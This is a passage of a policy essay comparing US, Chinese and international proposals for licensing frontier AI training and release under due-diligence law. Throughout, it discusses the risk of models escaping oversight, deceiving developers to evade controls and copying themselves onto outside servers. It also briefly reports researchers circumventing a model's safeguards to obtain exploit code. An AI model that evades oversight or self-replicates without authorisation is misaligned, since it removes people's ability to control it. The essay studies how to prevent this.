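In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework that would have required a licence to release a frontier model but not to train one. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or intended for sensitive fields such as bioengineering. A developer would have had to notify an oversight body before starting a training run, build in safeguards and protect the model from theft. The terms of the licence would have depended on the model's risk, so that anyone might download a low-risk model while only vetted customers could use a more dangerous one. The senators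 left open whether the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, an interagency body or a new agency should serve as the oversight body.

Under this framework, the authority would have known about each training run in advance and enforced security rules, but the company could have begun without its consent. The release evaluation also covered only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. An examiner could have tested whether a model could break into computers, but the model's ability to keep copies of itself running would not have been a separate ground for refusing release.

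In December 2024 the senators followed the framework with a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024). It would have created an AI Safety Review Office led by a new under secretary of commerce. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

By then support for licensing had weakened. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI had advocated licences for powerful models. According to the paper, the federal government later began to worry about overregulation and opposed state laws on frontier AI, while published safety frameworks became the common ground. Altman himself told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

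### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that replaced their licensing idea with compulsory testing for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to ObjectSecurity, a security company, the Energy Department would run the tests, some of them classified, and developers could not deploy a covered system without complying with the programme. The penalty for a violation would be at least $1 million a day.

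This looks like a release licence, but the bill does not make deployment depend on a good result. The developer only has to take part and hand over the information that the department requests. A company that had co-operated could still release a model that did badly. Officials would then know about the danger but would need some other legal power to act on it.

The bill deals with loss of control more directly than the earlier frameworks. The programme would collect evidence on scenarios in which a system pursues goals its designers did not intend, or evades their attempts to oversee it or shut it down. This description would cover a model that escaped and copied itself against its developer's wishes. It would fit less well if a thief stole the weights and told the model to spread, since the model would be following its operator's instructions.

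The bill could also lead to stronger measures later. Under the U.S. Senate text, the energy secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in most fields), which could include "potential nationalization". The bill would therefore do a good deal to meet a state's duty to seek information about the risk, but much less to prevent harm in the meantime.

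### The September 2026 negotiations

Several incidents in the summer of 2026, in which AI agents escaped human oversight, revived interest in the subject. In mid-September, Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, described two proposals competing with theirs and found that none of the three had a date for a vote. Kennedy, who had asked Altman for ideas in 2023, now planned his own bill for an AI "kill switch". Such a switch could be useful while a model runs only on its developer's computers, but the developer may be unable to shut down copies that the model has set up on machines in other countries.

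Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Under a ban, no authority has to process applications or set conditions, because nobody can get permission. But superintelligence is difficult to define for this purpose, because officials would have to predict before a run starts whether the resulting model would qualify. A ban would also do little to prevent models from copying themselves, because a model might be able to do that long before it surpassed people in most fields.

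Meanwhile, a bipartisan group of senators was negotiating a broader bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The senators were debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026).

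A duty of care is the domestic counterpart of due diligence, because it judges a company by its efforts. The power to demand proof would also put the burden of proof on the company, which holds most of the evidence. But a company could carry on until it received a demand, so this power would work only if the secretary knew when to use it.

The bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety stalled. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that senators were divided over how far the bill should go. By September 29, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that the group could even introduce a bill before the November elections.

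Campaigners had been asking for more than the draft offered. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and other groups wrote to Senate leaders. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards, independent evaluators to examine models before both internal and external deployment, and states to keep the right to pass stricter laws. They did not ask for a training licence, even though they were very worried about extinction, which suggests that the idea had largely dropped out of the debate since 2023.

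Other proposals were less specific or narrower. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents six principles from Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, to guide legislation and executive action. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Rep. Whitesides's office promoted, would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, to track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own. The bill would help the government learn about the risk but would not give it any new power to stop anything.

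### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

The FRONTIER Act has two versions, which differ on some important points. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original with four cosponsors on July 23, 2026, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. They took it from a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives the FRONTIER Act's number as H.R. 9925.

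The July bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier adds duties to those of the tier below. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes the tiers as follows.

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of deployment; report critical safety incidents |
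| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Submit to continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation |

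The government would license only the verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess whether a company is controlling its risks well enough. Developers would have these duties but would not need a licence. A verification organisation could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the weakness and the company had failed to fix it. This gives the organisations a good reason to report weaknesses in writing. They would have access to a company's unredacted records at any time, but the company would still decide whether to train, use or release its model.

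A well-funded laboratory could stay in the lowest tier for a long time if it had no revenue. Spending $12 billion on research over three years would meet the top tier's spending threshold, but the laboratory would still not have to publish a safety framework or admit a verification organisation, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also leaves a gap before training, because it counts a company as a frontier developer only once it has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. If the hypothetical company had never attempted a run of this size, it would have no duties to the government under the bill until the run began. Even after it qualified as a large developer, it would have at least 90 days to publish a safety framework, and it might finish training in that time.

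An experienced developer would already have a framework when it started its next run. The framework must cover the security of the model's weights and the company's decisions on internal use, so the bill addresses theft and the period before release. But the company's promises would apply to all its models, and no official would have to look at the plans for a particular run.

### How the July bill measures danger

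The July bill concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

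That bar is far higher than the "significant harm" of international law. If a self-copying model shut down a hospital abroad and ten patients died, the harm would be significant under international law but not catastrophic under the bill. It is also unclear how "single incident" would apply to a model that spread to thousands of machines over several months and did a little damage on each.

The definition excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government. That may be sensible in domestic politics, since the military has its own chain of command. But the United States would need other rules for government laboratories, because the Pulp Mills formula covers them too.

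Verification organisations would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage and will probably bring $2 billion in benefits. The expected loss is:

0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million

The model passes because $2 billion is more than $500 million. But most of the benefits might go to American customers while much of the loss falls on people abroad. Due diligence can also require more than this test does. If a $20 million security upgrade would halve the risk, a careful government would probably have to insist on it even though the model already passes.

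The July text mentions loss of control several times, but its definitions neither explain the term nor mention self-replication. Critical safety incidents include loss of control, unauthorized exfiltration of weights, and a model's deception to get around its developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If a model copied itself to an outside server, the company would clearly have to report an incident, but the ability to do so would not count as one. A large developer that discovered this ability in a test would have to report it only if it amounted to a catastrophic risk.

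The bill requires the under secretary of commerce for AI security to take account of better algorithms when reviewing the compute threshold. Better algorithms are normally a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill allows the under secretary only to raise it. Congress would have to pass a new law to bring smaller models that could replicate themselves within the definition.

### Emergency orders in the July bill

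The strongest power in the July bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Because the power covers development, the secretary could stop a training run.

If a verification organisation decides halfway through a run that the model poses such a risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, usually after giving the company a chance to fix the problem. A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days. Together the two orders could stop the run for 135 days, after which the secretary would need a new finding to keep it stopped. At a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order.

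A licence would reverse this arrangement by making the company justify its run before starting. An emergency order is also hard to use in advance. A risk is imminent only if it is "present or impending", and the secretary would struggle to show that about a model that does not yet exist. A company might argue that a half-trained model is not a frontier model until its training passes 10²⁶ operations. The emergency power covers "development", which is a good answer to that argument, but a statute could easily settle the point.

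An ordinary violation would carry a fine of up to $1 million a day. Breaking an emergency order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, plus criminal liability if the breach was wilful. Over 90 days, the maximum fine would be $90 million for one ordinary violation and $900 million for breaking an order. A company in the top tier will have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, so 90 days of fines for an ordinary violation would be less than 1 percent of that spending. The threat of prosecution is probably a stronger deterrent than either fine.

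Rep. Trahan's office describes this section as the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore give the government a clear power to stop dangerous models but bar it from using other powers to do so.

The July version also prohibits states from adding their own obligations on transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said this uniform national standard would avoid a patchwork of state rules. The bill does not explicitly prohibit a state training licence, but any such licence would need reports and tests, so developers would have a strong basis for challenging it.

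By September 17, the House had made little progress on AI legislation. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the floor for a vote.

### The revised FRONTIER Act

Trahan's revised bill keeps the general approach of the July version but drops its override of state law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

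Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, although Trahan has said they are still talking. The change on state law may be part of the reason, since a single national standard was one of the original bill's selling points.

Hashim and colleagues call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards. Independent verification organisations would examine the models, and the government could block any it considered dangerous. Companies would have more freedom to choose their safeguards, which is useful while researchers disagree about which ones work.

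However, the lack of standards would make the blocking power harder to use. An official trying to block a model under the revised FRONTIER Act would have no federal limit to cite, like Uruguay's limit for phosphorus, and would have to show from the evidence in each case that the model was too dangerous. A company with good lawyers could prolong the dispute, and a cautious official might not try to block the model at all.

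Other governments would also struggle to assess the American system. If a model later caused harm abroad, they could ask whether the regulator had used its power sensibly, but they could not show that it had ignored its own limit.

### The MONITOR Act

Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest licensing proposal pending in Congress. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime in which a company needs approval before releasing an advanced model. They think it would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. Schiff introduced the bill on December 3, 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

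Independent verification organisations would do the assessments, and the new Commerce Department regulator would decide on release. The company would have to wait for that decision, however long it took, so MONITOR would meet the Article 6 standard for release.

Under MONITOR, a company could train a model, give it to thousands of employees and let it write code for the next model without yet needing approval. MONITOR would therefore do more to prevent misuse by the public, such as seeking help with weapons, than to prevent replication, where the danger begins before release.

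Schiff is aware that outsiders know too little about what happens inside AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he wrote that one of the most promising ideas was to place truly independent monitors inside the companies to evaluate and report risks, and he wanted legislation to require this of every company. Such monitors could learn of a dangerous run well before the company applied for approval, and the government could then use its power to block models. But officials would be intervening because they had noticed a problem, and the company would not need a licence in advance.

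### The SAFE AI Act draft

The SAFE AI Act would intervene before a developer uses a model internally. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of it on November 19, 2026. They released the draft text on December 2, as Targeted News Service reported, but had not yet introduced it as a bill.

Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals.

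Its use of government evaluators fits the Pulp Mills formula well, as Uruguay's own sampling of the river did. Under MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act, the government would depend more on private assessors. Official evaluators would give the government first-hand evidence, if it could recruit enough qualified people and keep them from getting too close to the companies where they worked.

On this account, the SAFE AI draft is still not quite a licensing law. The company must let evaluators test its model and must meet the standards, but once the tests are complete, it can apparently release the model unless the secretary blocks it. The practical difference may be small, because an evaluator who finds that a model fails the standards can cite a rule. It matters more when the results are unclear, since uncertainty would delay release under MONITOR but might not under SAFE AI.

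Under the draft's most unusual provision, CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to keep a specified level of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on inputs could restrict training itself. Suppose a company's last model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and CAISI allowed each new run to use at most twice the compute of the previous one. The company could use 10²⁷ FLOP for its next run without permission, but a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would be unlawful. This differs from a training licence because no official reviews the smaller run. The limit alone would not stop that run even if the company's security was poor or its previous model had already replicated itself.

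Limits on capability growth are harder to apply in advance, so CAISI would probably need tests at intervals during training and a duty to stop if the model improved too quickly. The human oversight requirement could also help prevent replication, for example if a person had to approve any action a model took to obtain more computing power.

The sanctions would apply at different times. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop models that posed a serious and immediate danger. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Liability would give companies a reason to be careful before training, but it would work poorly for a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

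Timing is the draft's main weakness. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Epoch AI has measured fivefold annual growth in training compute, and at that rate the largest run would become about eleven times larger in that period. Until the other measures took effect, officials could stop a dangerous model but would have few routine ways of finding out about one. A state that knows of a serious risk would struggle to explain such a long gap unless it used its existing powers to fill it.

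### Permission before training, and loss of control

A company could start a frontier training run without permission under the July FRONTIER Act, and Hashim and colleagues report no requirement for permission before training in any of the three December proposals. Altman's 2023 suggestion came closer to requiring it, because it covered development as well as release. The 2024 framework by Romney and his colleagues required notice before training but not permission. If Article 6 were binding and covered software, none of the December proposals, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, would satisfy it for the training stage.

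The more flexible version of the prevention duty requires only a timely official check, and SAFE AI comes closest to providing one before internal use. It could probably meet the standard for training too if Congress required companies to submit a short filing with their security plan and forecasts before each large run, and made clear that officials could stop a run based on that evidence.

Altman specifically named replication in 2023, while the later bills use broader phrases such as loss of control and human oversight. Those phrases can cover forms of escape that nobody has thought of yet, but an examiner needs to know what to test, and a developer needs to know what result would stop its model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI (2026)* offers a possible middle way. It proposes government hazard levels that would include loss of control, with set safeguards for each level,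 much like biosafety levels for laboratories. A test of replication capability could help determine a model's level.

Any December proposal that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The table compares the terms of the December proposals with those of the earlier plans.

| Proposal | What needs permission | Stage | Who decides | Main conditions | Sanction |
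|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony (2023) | Work above a capability threshold | Development and release | A new agency | Safety standards, capability tests and audits | Loss of licence |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | Developing advanced or high-risk models | Not clearly fixed | An independent oversight body | Registration, risk management and testing | Enforcement by the body and private lawsuits |
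| Romney group's framework (2024) | Release of a model above 10²⁶ operations | Release, with notice before training | An oversight body, form left open | Safeguards against four risks, and security | Refusal or restriction of the licence |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | No approval, but deployment requires compliance with testing | Deployment | Energy Department | Taking part and supplying information | At least $1 million a day |
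| Senate draft (September 2026) | No general permission reported | Government could block unsafe models | Federal government | Reasonable steps to prevent harm | Blocking the model |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Nothing for developers; verification organisations need licences | Duties from the start of training | The developer, subject to emergency orders from the commerce secretary | Safety framework, audits and assessments, depending on tier | Fines, emergency orders and prosecution |
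| Revised FRONTIER Act | No general permission reported | Government could block dangerous models | Commerce Department regulator | Independent evaluation, without binding federal standards | Blocking the model |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Release | Commerce Department regulator | Independent evaluation | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | No general permission reported, but testing is compulsory | Before internal or external deployment | Commerce secretary and CAISI | Government standards, growth limits and human oversight | Civil penalties, blocking, emergency orders and liability |

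## Approval without a statute, and licensing proposals outside Congress

While those bills waited in Congress, the Trump administration began to control the release of frontier models without a new law. In June 2026 it made one company withdraw two models and persuaded another to hold back a third. Officials deny that this is licensing, and if they are right, the United States cannot present it to other states as a licensing system.

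### The order of June 2

The administration took office opposed to AI regulation. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces its change of position to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was alarmingly good at hacking. By May the White House had drafted an order that would have asked developers to show such models to the government for up to 90 days before release. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), President Trump pulled the draft on May 21, reportedly because he feared it would make it harder for American companies to compete with Chinese ones.

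Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, but the version Trump signed on June 2 had 30. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found only one other notable change, which added the commerce secretary to the officials the drafting agencies must consult.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, relies on a classified test of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no deadline for officials to decide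 whether a model qualifies, so the process could last longer than 30 days.

One clause of the order provides that nothing in its section authorizes a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. Because the clause mentions development, it covers licences for training as well as release. But its effect is narrower than its supporters suggest. It means only that this section does not create a licensing power. It does not limit the powers officials hold under other laws, one of which the government used ten days later.

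### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On June 12 the US government directed the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including people in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

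The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is correct, the government restricted one company's product for something its competitors' products could also do.

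The government has not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly about computer chips bound for China, but never one this broad. Just Security describes the power as covering activities that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Applying it to a model that finds software bugs seems to strain that power, although nobody outside the government can check the reasoning.

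Officials allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again on June 26, and withdrew the controls altogether on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "a license is no longer required" to export the models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. His wording confirms that a licence requirement existed for 18 days. It applied to two models from one company, began three days after their release, and was unrelated to how the company trained them.

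### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science, had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. According to Axios, the US government had never before asked an American AI company to limit a model before its release.

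The preview began the next day with 20 partners. Sam Altman told his staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was acting at the government's request and did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. It said it went along because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

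CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government. The general release followed on July 9.

A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted", that companies alone decide when and how widely to release, and that the June order bars mandatory licensing. The last claim overstates the order, which does not authorize mandatory licensing but does not prohibit it either.

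### A framework that few people have read

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary process. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials showed it to more than ten large companies. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download.

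高 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, added in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* that only the companies at the meeting would see the details, and that three senior officials were jointly leading the work because the White House had put nobody in sole charge. Five Democratic senators had written before the meeting to ask what standards the government used and why it had restricted Anthropic.

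The exemption for open models is hard to defend as a way of preventing harm abroad. Anthropic could withdraw its closed models within hours, but nobody can recall published weights, so a check before release is most useful for the open models that the framework exempts. The likely reason for the exemption is commercial, since American makers of open models compete with cheap Chinese ones.

The process has changed little since. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and its president cited the US review. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that this review was voluntary and that the European Union had no pre-release check. On September 9, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right had called for the framework's publication. The White House still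 had not released it the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. At the end of the month, six companies signed a White House accord on audits and internal controls. Duball explains in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that this accord is also voluntary.

In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the NSA for both setting the threshold and deciding which models cross it, because no outside expert can catch the agency's mistakes. Companies also cannot know what makes a customer a "trusted partner", because no criteria exist. The federation proposed that the government publish criteria and that government-funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, assess the models. Federal agencies would still make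 the final decision.

### Whether the practice amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government now acts as a licensing authority because it determines the standards for new models, who gets them early and when the public may have them. This system developed in steps. After the June 12 letter, companies no longer dared to refuse to take part in what had been a voluntary programme. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6, having seen what had happened to its rival.

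The think tank objects to a president restricting a dangerous model in secret and without authority from Congress. An administration could, for example, favour a company in which the president's family had invested, or give one political party early access before an election. The think tank does not object to the government restricting such a model, and concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and court review.

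Lawyers who read only the order reached the opposite conclusion. WilmerHale, in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, found no licensing requirement, compulsory testing or government veto, and advised clients that developers keep control of their release dates. But WilmerHale wrote this on the day of the signing, before the government had restricted anyone. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, found no penalties for staying out, but warned that a company that did might lose government contracts or its place among the trusted partners.

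Both readings are partly right. Under the text of the order, a company may release its model once the access period is over, whether or not officials have replied, so the system is voluntary notification. With GPT-5.6, however, OpenAI waited until officials were satisfied, as it would under a release licence. The system is therefore voluntary until officials become worried about a model, and then companies behave as if they needed permission. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said this was a soft system of compliance, because a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a security risk.

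Still, OpenAI may simply have chosen to stay on good terms with the government. No one could be sure unless a company refused a request and released its model anyway, and few companies would want to do that.

### Rule or measure

Due diligence requires a state to adopt appropriate rules and measures, and to exercise vigilance and control over operators. The American practice meets the requirement for measures better than the requirement for rules.

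| US action in 2026 | Who can read it | Could the company refuse? | Stage it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of June 2 | Everyone | Yes | Before release to trusted partners |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 12 | Anthropic and the government | No | After release |
| Request to OpenAI, June | OpenAI and the government | Formally, yes | Before general release |
| August framework | Companies that the White House briefed | Formally, yes | Before release of closed models |

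The letter to Anthropic was plainly a measure. It took effect immediately, and it shows that the US government can control an operator when it wants to. It was not much of a rule, because a rule sets out in advance what people must do. No other developer could have learned from the letter which safeguards would be good enough, and apparently Anthropic could not either.

In Pulp Mills, the International Court of Justice counted the conditions in a single factory's permit among Uruguay's rules, and a government lawyer might cite this in reply. But the factory's operator, Botnia, knew its conditions, including numerical limits, before it started operating, whereas Anthropic learned of its restriction three days after release and had no such limits to go by.

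International law does not usually require a rule to come from a particular branch of government, so an executive order that bound developers and set clear criteria could count as a rule even without a statute. An order would be easier to revoke than a statute, which is a reason to doubt how long the protection would last. The fuller 2025 version of the formula includes legislation, but only as one part of a national system.

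Secrecy is harder to judge. A state may have good reasons to hide how it tests a model for hacking skills, because developers could train a model to pass a test they had seen, but it has much less reason to hide who must take the test or what follows from failing it. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, and the Court drew no conclusion from the refusal and looked at what the ships had done. A court that treated the August framework the same way would not hold the secrecy against the United States, but the United States could hardly rely on a document it would not show.

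The unpublished practice can count as a measure, and the framework might count as a rule if it bound the companies and the government were willing to prove its contents. At present, neither condition is met. The voluntary process also tests only for hacking skills, not for replication capability as a whole, and it may happen long after internal use has begun. The practice doesn't require anyone to examine a training run before it begins. The events of 2026 would change very little for the hypothetical company in the first section.

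A home state that has pulled one model from the market over its hacking skills, and delayed another, cannot easily argue that the danger from a stronger successor is unforeseeable.

### China's filing system

China has had a published system since August 15, 2023, when the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies. Under Article 17, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities.

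In practice, the regulator's provincial office examines the application and passes it to the national office, and the company waits for a filing number before it opens the service to the public. Although the process is called "filing", which suggests that a company can send in a form and carry on, it is a release licence because the service stays closed if the authority does nothing.

China's filing requirement is not a training licence. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese company could therefore train a frontier model and use it internally, or offer it only to customers abroad, without filing under these measures. Article 7 does regulate training data, requiring lawful sources and respect for intellectual property and personal information. Under a 2024 technical document, which led to a national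 standard the next year, companies were to reject a data source if more than 5 percent of it was illegal or harmful. But the authorities check compliance after the training run is over, when the company applies to launch its service.

The assessment mainly covers what the model says to users, such as politically forbidden content, discrimination and infringement of people's rights. An October 2023 draft of the technical document included general advice to be careful with AI that might deceive people or replicate itself. This was early for an official text, but the draft had no test for these risks that a model could fail.

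China's approach is closer to a rule than that of the United States, because Chinese companies know that they need approval and roughly what the authorities will examine. But the Chinese rule is meant to protect the public and the political order at home, while the duty to prevent harm is owed to other states. A Chinese model could pass every question about forbidden content and still be able to copy itself onto servers in Brazil. The United States has shown more interest in dangers that cross borders.

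### An organisation that would certify states

Neither country's system lets other governments tell whether it is adequate. Robert Trager and eleven co-authors proposed a remedy in *International Governance of Civilian AI: A Jurisdictional Certification Approach* (2023), an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for the oversight of civilian AI and certify the states that met them. It would not certify companies or individual models. Each state would license and inspect its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the state did this properly.

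Trager and his co-authors borrowed the idea from bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well governments supervise their airlines. The audits matter because other countries can restrict flights from a state whose supervision is poor. For AI, certified states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states specialised chips. A state might have to adopt both restrictions before it could be certified, which would give every certified state a reason to want its trading partners certified too.

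This design fits the law of due diligence unusually well because it applies the same test as the Pulp Mills formula. It would also give a court a benchmark for judging a state's conduct. States would have to license training only if members agreed on standards that required it. In that case, a state that let its companies start frontier runs without permission would lose its certificate and could also lose access to chips and markets.

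The proposal depends on the countries that most need supervising. The United States has most of the frontier developers and designs most of the chips, so a threat to cut it off from either is not very convincing. A small country with one ambitious laboratory would feel much more pressure. The proposal also excludes military AI, which the Pulp Mills formula covers.

Certification would depend on auditors being able to tell what a state's developers were doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which Trager wrote with Ben Harack and others, examines how states could check one another's compliance with AI agreements.

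### National regulators that would license developers

ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, proposes licensing companies much more directly. Its plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and three co-authors, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Each country would set up an AI regulator and later join a treaty that applied similar limits everywhere.

The regulators would issue separate licences for operating large amounts of computing power, training powerful models and putting them to use. A company would have to apply before starting a frontier run, so a country that adopted the plan would meet the Article 6 standard for training.

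ControlAI would also prohibit developers outright from building AI that improves other AI systems or that can break out of the environment its developer runs it in. Unauthorized replication would be unlawful too. The word "unauthorized" is necessary because companies routinely run thousands of copies of the same model to serve customers. A law would have to specify who may authorize a copy, and on whose computers.

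Banning models from copying themselves also differs from banning models that are able to. A ban on copying is easy to state, but a developer breaks it only once a copy has escaped, and prosecuting the developer does not bring the copy back. A ban on the ability could stop a model before a copy escapes, but it would also cover many useful models, because replication relies largely on ordinary software engineering skills.

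Many governments would reject the plan's larger aim. A government that wanted its companies to build superintelligence could not accept the 20-year ban, but it could still adopt the licences. ControlAI would probably see licences without the ban as managing a race that it wants to stop.

The two proposals could also work together, with ControlAI's regulators issuing the licences and an organisation like Trager's checking that they did not approve every application. Licensing would not make a country's neighbours safer if its government never refused a training run or attached a condition.

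## Writing licence conditions against self-replication

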